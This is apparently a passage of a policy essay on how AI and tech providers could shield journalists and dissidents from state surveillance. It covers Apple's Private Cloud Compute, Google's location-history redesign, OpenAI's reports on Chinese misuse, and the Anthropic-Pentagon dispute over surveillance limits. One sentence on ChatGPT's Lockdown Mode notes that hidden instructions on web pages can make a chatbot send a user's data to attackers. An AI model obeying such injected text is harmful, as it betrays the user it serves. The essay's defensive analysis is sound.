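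By then Grindr had already added a PIN lock and disguised icons, which make the app look like an ordinary one such as a calculator. These protect a man when someone else has his phone. An officer glancing at the screen may miss the app, though one who has read about the feature knows what to look for. Outside researchers have tested Grindr's protection against tracking and repeatedly broken it, but the public evidence on the icons and the PIN is mostly Grindr's own description of them.

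### Designing first for the person most at risk

In *Digital Crime Scenes* (2022), Afsaneh Rigot, who researches technology and human rights in the Middle East and North Africa, examined how digital evidence is used in court against LGBTQ people in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia. Police there often don't need sophisticated surveillance, because they can take someone's phone and read their chats.

Companies usually treat a gay man in Cairo as an "edge case", an unusual user whose problems they can address after launch. In *Design From the Margins*, Rigot (2022) argues that companies leave out the needs of the most marginalised users when they develop major technologies. She proposes a design method in which companies begin with those users and carry their needs through to the finished product. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Design From the Margins* (2022), this would benefit all users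 as well as the companies.

The method mostly favours giving everyone the same safeguards, designed around the dangers users face in Cairo rather than California. If a dating app hides everyone's exact location, a man keeps that protection when he travels or if his country is missing from a list of high-risk countries. The same feature also protects a woman in Ohio from a violent ex-husband.

Rigot's approach is harder to apply when people at risk need different things. Some Afghans needed their posts to disappear, while others wanted to keep evidence of Taliban abuses for a future trial, and deleting everything would have destroyed that evidence. PEN America's *The Taliban Takeover Is Forcing Afghans to Delete Their Photos and Posts* argues that whole populations need a way to hide their digital past without losing it. Some protections also make a product worse for everyone else, which is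 a reason to make them optional.

### Modes for people who may be targets

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, blocks most kinds of message attachment, disables link previews and restricts some web technologies, because spyware often gets into a phone through features like these. Anyone in any country can switch it on, but it is off by default. Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode* recommends it only for people who believe they may face a highly sophisticated attack.

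Since November 2021, Apple has also warned users when it believes state-backed or commercial spyware has attacked them. The warnings arrive by email and message and on the user's account page. They don't name the attacker or explain how Apple detected the attack, since that could help the attacker avoid detection next time. Google has sent warnings about government-backed attacks since 2012. Both companies respond to an attack on a particular person, so neither needs a list of hostile governments or has to know where that person lives, and an exile in Berlin can get the same warning as a colleague who stayed in Cairo.

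These measures have better evidence behind them than Facebook's lock. After Apple warned Thai activists in November 2021, researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto and Thai civil society groups examined phones and confirmed that Pegasus spyware had infected those of at least 30 people. Apple says it knows of no successful spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode on. Apple's statement alone would be weak evidence, but the head of Amnesty International's security lab, who investigates such attacks, hasn't seen one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Both may have missed some attacks, and few people use the mode.

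OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT in April 2026, when it introduced Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for personal accounts. OpenAI mentions journalists and political dissidents among those with most at stake. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*, the setting replaces passwords with passkeys (login credentials stored on a device) or physical security keys, and stops users from recovering an account by email or text message. Blocking recovery by text is useful against a hostile state, which may be able to make a telephone company redirect a user's texts. But the setting offers little protection if police force the user to unlock the phone that holds the passkey. It is available only to eligible accounts in countries where OpenAI supports ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*.

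ChatGPT also has a Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI launched for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services, so that hidden instructions on a web page are less likely to make it send a user's data to an attacker. Willison (2026) thinks the mechanism is promising because it doesn't rely on another AI model to spot the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* notes that the mode doesn't change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing.

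Protection under both settings varies by risk, and users judge their own risk. The settings make it harder to break into an account or trick the model, but they don't change how OpenAI responds to a valid legal demand.

### What a chatbot could copy

Facebook and Grindr mostly hid information from other users. That can work against a policeman posing as an ordinary user, and it suited Afghanistan because the Taliban had little chance of compelling an American company to hand over data. A chatbot already keeps people's conversations hidden from other users. The journalist in Cairo has more to fear from someone who takes her phone or demands her data from the provider, so she needs different protections.

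Hiding chat history would help a user if an officer searched her phone. A chatbot could keep the conversations she chose behind a separate PIN and leave them out of search results and notifications. She could then hide her interview notes without losing them, an option PEN America wanted for Afghans. The provider would still have a copy, and an officer who suspected a hidden folder could demand the PIN.

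Fast deletion would help more if it applied to the provider's copy. An emergency button could start deleting that copy immediately, whereas OpenAI usually takes up to 30 days. The button would also have to cover saved memories, which can remain after the conversations they came from are deleted. Someone under arrest can't press a button, so a provider could let users name a friend in advance who can have the account locked, much as Twitter offered to suspend accounts that Afghans couldn't access. The friend shouldn't be able to read the account, in case the police arrest the friend too.

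Shorter retention doesn't depend on the user reacting quickly. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, lets people set new chats to disappear after 24 hours, and Meta promoted the option in Ukraine and Russia. An AI provider could make a similar period the default across a country after a coup or a wave of arrests. Because the default would apply to everyone there, a short history wouldn't mark anyone as a dissident. The provider might keep flagged conversations longer so it can still catch misuse, but only if criticism of the government never triggers a flag.

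The evidence from Afghanistan most strongly supports letting users sign up without a phone number, since anonymity seems to have worked there against a government with limited technical means. Anonymous sign-up would offer less protection from a state that can match network records to a provider's logs. It would also make bans easier to evade, which is a serious drawback given that the Tumbler Ridge killer opened a second ChatGPT account. A provider could accept an email address instead in countries where SIM cards are registered in their owners' names, and limit how much a new account can do until it has some history.

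In response to the coup in Myanmar, Facebook indefinitely stopped government agencies there from using its normal channel to request the removal of posts. An AI provider could similarly stop accepting direct requests for user data from a new military government, and require every request to go through an American court or the emergency procedure. Users wouldn't have to switch anything on or know the rule existed.

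## Designs that leave the provider with nothing to hand over

A promise to refuse a new military government's requests protects users only as long as the company keeps it. A company can also redesign a product so that the company no longer holds the data and has none to give any government. Google did this with users' location history.

### Google's location history

Location History was an optional Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Users could look up their past movements in Google Maps. Google kept these records on its own servers, so it could search all of them at once.

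American police took advantage of this with geofence warrants. The police draw a boundary around a place and choose a period, rather than naming a suspect, and the company must find the phones that were there. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes one from Midlothian, Virginia, where a man robbed a credit union in May 2019. Google first gave the police anonymised positions for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. The police picked out some of those phones, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. After the police shortened the list again, Google named three users. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

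Other geofences covered far more people. In a brief to the Court, Google (2026) described its successful challenge to a warrant for the location data of more than a thousand people at funeral services in a New Mexico mosque. Google has objected to over 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, and the police never replied to more than 2,500 of those objections. Many of those requests can't have been very important to the investigation, or the police doubted that a judge would back them.

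In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. A prosecutor in a state that banned it could, in principle, draw a geofence around a clinic and ask who had been inside. A week later Google promised to automatically delete records of visits to abortion clinics and other sensitive places (Bass, 2022, *Google to delete user data on trips to abortion clinics*). To keep that promise, Google had to recognise every sensitive place, and it did this badly. *Google found to inconsistently delete user abortion clinic location data* (IAPP) reports that Washington Post reporters visited clinics in California and Florida and found that Google didn't consistently delete the visits and kept their abortion-related searches.

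In December 2023, Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* announced a simpler solution. The diary would move to the user's own device, and Google would encrypt any backup so that it couldn't read it. For people turning the service on for the first time, the default deletion period would fall from 18 months to three. *Google’s Location Data Policy Update*, by the privacy group EPIC, pointed out that Google had failed to keep its 2022 promise and had set no firm date for the new one. By July 2025, Google had deleted or moved every diary on its servers, so it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History.

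This uniform safeguard works better than the selective one it replaced. Google no longer has to decide which clinics are sensitive or which governments are dangerous, and the journalist in Cairo gets the same protection as a patient in Texas. The drawback is that the Midlothian police would now have to find the robber without Google's location data.

Chatrie's own case isn't over. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the police conducted a search when they obtained his location data, because people reasonably expect such data to stay private even when a company stores it. The vote was 6–3, according to Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*. The police therefore needed a valid warrant, but the Court left the lower courts to decide whether theirs was supported by probable cause and specific enough, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme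 Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains. By October 20, the federal appeals court in Richmond had scheduled the case for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

The Record notes that the ruling could still affect older cases and companies that keep location data on their servers. It may also protect chat logs, since the Court compared Location History to emails and documents that users regard as their own. But Google's redesign works regardless of what the courts decide. If they approve narrower geofence warrants, American police will still be able to use them against any company that has the data, and Egyptian police don't need an American judge's approval to pressure a company in Cairo.

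### Private AI processing, step by step

A phone can store its own location history, but it can't run the largest AI models. Those run in data centres, and the machine that answers a question has to have it in readable form, so end-to-end encryption is impossible. The alternative is to build a machine that gives nobody else a way to read the text and erases it after answering.

Apple has described its version in the most detail. Its AI features, Apple Intelligence, handle what they can on the phone and send harder requests to a system called Private Cloud Compute. Suppose the journalist asks her iPhone to summarise a long interview with a former prisoner. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens to her notes.

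Her phone first leaves her identity out of the request. It attaches a single-use credential that proves the request is legitimate without identifying her, then sends the request through a relay run by another company. The relay can see her IP address but can't read the request, and Apple's machines receive the request without her address.

The phone also checks Apple's servers before it sends them anything. Apple offers it a small group of servers, and each has to provide a certificate and a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running. The phone sends the notes only if the fingerprint matches one in a public log of the software Apple has released, and it encrypts the notes so that only the servers that pass this check can open them.

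One of the servers then decrypts the notes, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes both. Apple left out the usual tools for logging in remotely or recording what a server does, so its engineers can't look at the notes even while repairing a fault. Only preset measurements can leave the machine. The server also changes its storage encryption keys each time it restarts, which makes anything accidentally left there unreadable.

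Outsiders can check much of this. Apple publishes every version of the software it puts into service, some of the source code, and a simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac. It also pays people who find serious flaws. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the plans and judged the design "far better than many other existing designs". It cautioned that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it didn't use the system to train models, since training keeps traces of the data.

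If Egyptian police ordered Apple to hand over last month's notes, Apple would have none to give them. An order to start copying future requests would be more dangerous. Apple would have to write new software and enter the software's fingerprint in the public log before any phone would use it, so an order like the British one would be hard to keep secret for long. But Apple can wait up to 90 days before publishing the software itself, and the phone checks only that a version is in the log, not that anyone has examined it. Apple also writes the phone software that does this check, so users still have to trust that researchers are examining both programs.

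In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that its devices will still accept only software Apple has approved, and that the servers would get the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview. If the protections work as described, it matters much less who owns the data centre, because police who seized a server would find encrypted storage and no archive of conversations.

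### What other companies offer

Meta has begun rolling out Incognito Chat, which is designed so that Meta's servers keep a question only long enough to answer it. Axios compares the design to Apple's, but notes that Meta claims broad rights over ordinary conversations with its chatbot, including using them to personalise ads. Those rights cover the conversations of a user who forgets to switch to Incognito Chat. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. At launch it supported a few features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings, but not the Gemini chatbot.

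OpenAI and Anthropic have gone less far with the products most relevant to the journalist. In November 2025 OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages on the user's device, so even OpenAI couldn't read them. Anthropic published research in 2025 with the security firm Pattern Labs on processing requests inside protected hardware. Neither is a feature she can turn on. Chatbot companies commonly offer temporary chats, which they leave out of memory and training but can still read.

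The people with the most to fear from their governments are often the least likely to have access to these designs. At the end of 2025, Apple didn't offer Apple Intelligence on iPhones bought in mainland China, where public AI services need official approval. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use his company's AI for Chinese iPhones. If it does, users' protection will depend on who runs the servers and who approves their software, as it does with iCloud in Guizhou. China and Russia also block WhatsApp, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic serves either country. In Egypt, the obstacles are that Apple Intelligence needs a recent, expensive iPhone and, at the end of 2025, didn't support Arabic.

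### What stays exposed

Private processing protects the words of a request while a server handles them, but a chatbot service creates other records. If OpenAI offered subscribers private processing, it would still know the name on the payment card and when the account was opened. A prosecutor could learn that the journalist paid for a private chatbot in the week before a demonstration, but not what she asked it.

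Her telephone company can still see when her phone connects. With Apple's design, that connection attracts less attention than one to a service used only for private chats, because iPhones contact Apple all day for many reasons. If a state could also get the relay's records, it might match their times to those in her telephone company's records.

Memory is a harder problem. A server that deletes everything keeps no record that she is writing a book about prisons, so the product has to store that information elsewhere or do without it. Axios points out that Apple's approach limits how much it can personalise answers. A provider could store memories encrypted with a key that only she holds and let her phone send the relevant ones with each request. If it stores them in readable form, a government can ask for the memories instead of the conversations.

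None of this helps if the police have her unlocked phone. Google's redesign stops a prosecutor from searching everyone's location history to find out who went to a meeting, but it stores that history on the phone, which Egyptian police can reach more easily than a server in the United States. She loses little by this, because they could often have read the old history on a logged-in phone too. But she can no longer ask a friend abroad to log in to her account and delete it after her arrest, so the shorter default deletion period is an important part of the design.

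Finally, a request can leave the protected system. Apple lets users pass a question to ChatGPT, and Axios notes that Apple's guarantees don't apply to what OpenAI receives. A chatbot that searches the web creates the same risk, because the search engine receives the query. If someone asks about a named prisoner, the prisoner's name may end up in the search company's log even if the conversation with the chatbot is private.

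### States that use chatbots against their critics

A provider that can't read conversations can't see who is misusing its model, and some of those people work for the governments that users fear. If OpenAI couldn't read any conversations, it would lose the evidence for some of its most useful reports on misuse.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably in China, that were using ChatGPT to describe and improve a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) says the tool was meant to find online calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. They also had it translate announcements of Uyghur rights protests. Nover's *OpenAI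 digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* reports that the developers' requests for help fixing the tool's code set off OpenAI's detection systems. OpenAI then inferred the users' location from their working hours, their Chinese prompts and signs that people were typing by hand.

Eight months later OpenAI described more accounts that appeared to be connected to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs. Another asked who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and a third asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave the last two users only public information, which didn't include the answers. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether any Chinese agency had used the travel system, or a social media "probe" that another user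 was promoting (*PRC-linked abuse*, 2025).

The fullest account came in February 2026, after OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish regular reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against dissidents. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics and 300 staff in one province. They described operators posing as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, forging documents from an American county court, and spreading a fake obituary of the activist Jie Lijian.

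Some of this could have been boasting to superiors, so OpenAI's investigators looked for traces online. They found an X account for a "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary in August 2023. Voice of America reported in October 2023 that the rumour had spread on the Chinese internet that August. The investigators also found the rare hashtags that the user claimed colleagues had launched against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) makes only cautious claims about the rest, much of which happened offline or left no public evidence. It doesn't explain how OpenAI first noticed the user's account.

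These reports are valuable mainly as warnings. A dissident in California who has read about the fake immigration officials is better prepared when one calls. The bans probably achieved much less. The 2025 monitoring tool seems to have run mostly on Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, and the Chinese police unit was testing DeepSeek and Qwen. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the police apparently went ahead without it.

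That refusal didn't require a log, because the model made it while answering, so a sealed system could refuse the same request. With such a system, though, OpenAI wouldn't have seen the status report the user submitted afterwards, and wouldn't have learned from it that the campaign had gone ahead.

The people OpenAI is trying to catch can also look like those it might want to protect. OpenAI doesn't serve China, so a Chinese policeman and a Chinese dissident may both connect through a VPN, write in Chinese and ask about the same exiled critics. The policeman and a Uyghur student in Munich could both ask ChatGPT to translate the same protest announcement. OpenAI can tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation, which is also what a hostile government wants to read.

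### Keeping some monitoring without keeping everything

Providers could run a small model on the user's device or inside the sealed server to check each request and block dangerous ones, without any employee seeing the requests. A check on the server is harder to tamper with than one on a phone that the user controls. Either check should catch a plan to smear a politician but would probably miss a request to improve the grammar of a status report. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of the suspicious activity the company sees could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A check that examines one request at a time has very little context, and it can't investigate further, such as by searching for hashtags.

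The check could instead alert the provider. OpenAI proposed something like this alongside its encryption plan: automated systems would look for problems, and a small team would see only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life. Without such an exception, a sealed ChatGPT would have hidden the Tumbler Ridge killer's account from OpenAI's reviewers. But once a system can send out some conversations, a government can demand that it send others. Publishing the software would help outsiders notice a new reporting channel, but not necessarily a new subject being reported, because nobody can tell which subjects a neural network flags by reading its internal numbers. To find out, researchers would have to test it with material such as protest flyers as well as bomb threats.

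Keeping logs for a short time lets human investigators stay involved, but the right length is hard to choose. The user in the Takaichi case asked for a plan in mid-October 2025 and for help with the progress report at the end of the month. If OpenAI had deleted everything after a day, its staff would have seen two requests with no visible connection. With 30 days of logs, they could have connected them. A 30-day limit would also keep the journalist's older conversations from police in Cairo, but they could still ask for everything she typed in the month before her arrest, which is probably the month they care about most.

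Keeping only flagged conversations would leave no record of most people, but it could still expose human rights researchers. A system tuned to find the Chinese police reports would look for lists of dissidents, descriptions of harassment and questions about monitoring tools, and researchers type the same things. The provider would end up with a small archive of conversations about repression, which is a more convenient target than the full log. Investigators would also be unable to see what a newly flagged user had asked earlier. Flagging only a few dangers, such as planned violence and serious cyberattacks, would be much safer, but it would miss most of what OpenAI reported.

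Different rules for consumers and organisations would fit the scale of the danger better. Monitoring a whole population takes automated access to a model and a great many requests, whereas the journalist needs a few conversations a day. A provider could seal ordinary chats, limit how many each account can have, and keep logs for bulk access and for agents that write and run code. With these rules, a provider would still have had a good chance of catching the developers of the 2025 monitoring tool, who needed help with their code, but it would have missed the police officer polishing reports. OpenAI says that the accounts in its October 2025 report looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it, and a state employee with a personal account would get the same privacy as everyone else.

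That loss seems worth accepting for conversations with ordinary users. The officer could have used a model on a police computer to edit the reports, with no outside company watching, while the journalist may have no comparable alternative if her laptop can run only a weak model. The case for privacy is much weaker when a customer can connect a model to millions of people's records. Yet providers do roughly the reverse. OpenAI offers zero data retention to some business customers but not to people with personal accounts, so it may never store prompts from the organisations best equipped to watch others.

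## American military contracts and the surveillance of citizens

Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold their models to the American military, and few organisations are better equipped to watch people. The contracts let the military run the models on its own records, which may describe some people who use Claude or ChatGPT, but don't give it ordinary users' conversations. A provider can't protect the people in those records by deleting its own logs, so it has to limit how the military may use the models. In 2026 Anthropic's attempt to keep such a limit led to a dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

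### The restriction Anthropic wouldn't drop

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. These terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare.

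Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the rule. It couldn't see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the military version of Claude gave them, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. If an officer had broken the rule, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency could already buy one person's location history and read her public posts, but it didn't have enough analysts to do this for millions of people. A model could do much of the work.

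On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the military needs, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. In a statement for Anthropic, he accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that AI can sometimes "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

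### The penalties and the two court cases

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this boycott. The formal letter that reached Anthropic on March 4 was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts. Also on March 4, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

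Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by 2–1 |
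| Result | Label set aside and the wider ban ruled unlawful | Claude stays out of the department's supply chain |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it. The government's remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company to supply safe new versions.

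The Washington court thought new versions of Claude were enough reason to exclude Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a model, and that its good intentions don't matter under the 2018 law. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

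Under the majority's reading, a provider that insists on a surveillance limit risks losing the contract and receiving a label that keeps its model out of other contractors' work for the department. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December, so the Washington ruling stands.

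### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI had its own deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. EFF called such language "weasel words" and asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. An agency that had followed some internal procedure could describe almost any monitoring as constrained.

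OpenAI announced stronger wording on March 2. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the department may not use OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Sam Altman admitted the company's handling of the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic.

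The amendment closed a large gap, since the original wording didn't clearly cover purchased data. But it prohibits only surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* asks how this applies to Americans whose data appears in a large dataset collected for another reason. Techdirt is more suspicious, arguing that the NSA has for decades given such words meanings the public wouldn't expect.

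OpenAI says its own technical safeguards will also help prevent mass surveillance of US persons. These safeguards may well catch a request to track a named American. They would be less reliable with a file of phone locations, because such records rarely give the phone owner's nationality.

### Who counts as "domestic", and what counts as "lawful"

In American surveillance law, a US person is mainly a citizen or permanent resident, wherever they are. An Egyptian studying in Ohio on a temporary visa isn't one. The companies' wording therefore covers different people:

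| Person | Anthropic: "mass surveillance of Americans" | OpenAI: deliberate surveillance of US persons |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | covered | covered |
| American living in Cairo | covered | probably covered |
| Egyptian permanent resident in Ohio | unclear | covered |
| Egyptian student in Ohio | unclear | not covered |
| Egyptian in Cairo | not covered | not covered |

Amodei's public statement used a different phrase, "mass domestic surveillance", which would naturally include the student because he is in the United States.

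"Lawful" is harder to define. The department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But American agencies buy personal data that they would need a warrant to demand. Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026) quotes the researcher Wolfie Christl, who warns that the danger grows when agencies feed such data into opaque and error-prone AI systems. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling concerned location data that police had demanded, so the government can still argue that buying similar data is different. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop most of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

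Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets the government gather foreign intelligence by compelling American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners who are outside the country. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. The government may not target Americans this way, but if an American writes to a target, the government gets that message too. Agencies have been able to search the stored messages for Americans' names under certain rules.

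### One analysis, two women

Suppose a military office wants to know who is behind protests at American bases and embassies. It buys phone location records from a data broker and gives them to a model. The model picks out phones that were at several protests and infers each owner's address from where the phone is at night. It then matches the addresses to names and public posts, and writes a paragraph on each person's politics. One phone belongs to an American teacher in Ohio, and another to the journalist in Cairo, who was reporting on protests outside the American embassy.

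If the contract allowed all lawful uses but no others, the teacher's protection would depend on how the department's lawyers read the law. They could argue that buying her data wasn't a search and so needed no warrant. The military has internal rules on handling information about Americans, and the First Amendment protects her right to protest. But she could hardly go to court over a profile she didn't know existed.

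OpenAI's amended wording should prevent the analysis, because the office would be deliberately tracking her with bought data. Anthropic's restriction would protect her if the office profiled thousands of protesters, but arguably not if it looked up only a few, since that might not be "mass" surveillance. On this point, the terms OpenAI accepted seem stricter than the ones Anthropic was punished for defending, although the word "deliberate" gives the department more freedom in other cases.

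Neither restriction protects the journalist, and the American Constitution gives her little protection. The NSA might target her messages under Section 702 if it expected them to contain foreign intelligence, which the law defines broadly enough to include some information about foreign politics.

If the teacher then emails the journalist to compare notes, the NSA would get the teacher's messages too, and the department could say that it never intended to monitor an American. The journalist's lack of protection therefore weakens the teacher's protection.

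### Whether a supplier should set the limit

The department's main argument is that voters elected the president and Congress but not Amodei. Hegseth told him that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The British government also appealed to elected authority in its dispute with Apple. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system that the military relies on, because commanders can't be sure what it will do.

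That uncertainty is a real drawback. If a model misreads the situation and stops cooperating halfway through an operation, people could die. If the few companies with the best models all adopted the same restriction, they would in effect be making policy for the whole government.

But the clause the department wanted would leave most decisions to the department, not to voters or Congress. Its own lawyers would usually decide what was lawful, often in secret. If Congress hasn't addressed a new kind of surveillance, that doesn't mean voters approve of it. A supplier that refuses to take part gives Congress time to decide, and the government can still buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin's ruling left the department free to choose one.

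The democratic argument therefore supports the department's right to cancel the contract better than it supports the penalties. If the department needs certainty, it can reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. It didn't need to threaten Anthropic's business with other customers, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The penalties could also affect ordinary users, because a provider that has seen a government threaten so much of a competitor's revenue may be less willing to resist that government's demands for users' data.

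### Whether the limit should depend on nationality

There is a reasonable case for protecting Americans first. Their government can arrest them, tax them and take away their jobs, but it has much less power over people in Cairo. A government that profiles its critics at home can also make itself very hard to vote out. Militaries also need intelligence about foreigners, and in his statement Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

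This explains why Americans need strong protection, but not why foreigners should have none. The American government can't easily arrest the journalist, but it can give her profile to the Egyptian government, which can. She can't vote in American elections, and she would struggle to challenge the surveillance in an American court. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their chatbots to people in Egypt, so these restrictions don't protect some of their own customers.

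The companies' general usage policies are less selective about whom they protect. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibited tracking people's locations or communications without their consent, and using Claude to suppress dissent. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited profiling people from private information without permission, and required OpenAI's approval for national security work. Neither surveillance rule depended on the nationality of the person watched. A marketing firm that ran the protest analysis on the journalist would have broken both policies, but an American military office could run it without breaking the surveillance restriction that either company has described in its defence contract.

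OpenAI's position is especially unclear, because its published red line against mass surveillance applies to every use of its models and doesn't mention nationality. If it binds the military too, the department can't use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Egyptians, and OpenAI should say so. If the military is exempt, OpenAI should publish the exemption.

A better restriction would depend on what the customer does. A provider could prohibit building profiles of people because of peaceful political activity, in any country, while allowing intelligence work on specific threats. The office could investigate someone who had talked about bombing the embassy, but not everyone who had protested outside it. The department would probably object that it can't always tell which protesters are dangerous without looking at all of them. Police could say the same about protesters in Ohio, but American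 law doesn't usually accept that as a reason to search everyone. While the Washington ruling stands, however, a provider that insists on this restriction could receive the same label as Anthropic.

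## The case for uniform safeguards, the case for varied ones, and who decides

A surveillance rule based on what the customer does would protect both Americans and Egyptians, but the wording in the companies' defence contracts mainly protects Americans. Providers face a similar choice over the logs they keep, the orders they obey and the questions their models answer. They could give everyone the same strong protection, keep a common minimum and add to it for people at risk, follow each country's law, or leave any country where they can't keep the minimum.

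### The same strong protection for everyone

If everyone gets the same protection, the provider doesn't have to work out who is in danger or where they are. The protection also reaches people at risk in countries that nobody would put on a list of dictatorships. And the police can't infer anything about a person from a protection that everyone has.

Strong privacy for everyone also protects people whom almost anyone would want the police to find. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an American child-safety investigation in which a suspect shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover FBI officer in an anonymous chat. Investigators then asked OpenAI who had typed them. Abdalla considers the request appropriately limited and says it helped to solve the case, though police could misuse the same technique. If OpenAI had stored no prompts, there would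 have been nothing to match the suspect's prompts against.

Deleting conversations would also make the service worse for ordinary users, since providers use stored conversations to personalise answers and make them more accurate. Most users don't fear their government, and a company that must choose one rule for everyone will probably choose one that suits the majority. If OpenAI deleted every chat after a day to protect dissidents, students would complain about losing last month's notes. A uniform rule meant to provide strong protection could easily be weakened until it provides only moderate protection.

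Neither problem arises with safeguards that have no downside for most users, such as warning people before disclosing their data or contesting bulk orders, so there is little reason to vary them. The harder cases are safeguards that make the service less useful, such as keeping no history at all.

### A common minimum, with additions for people at risk

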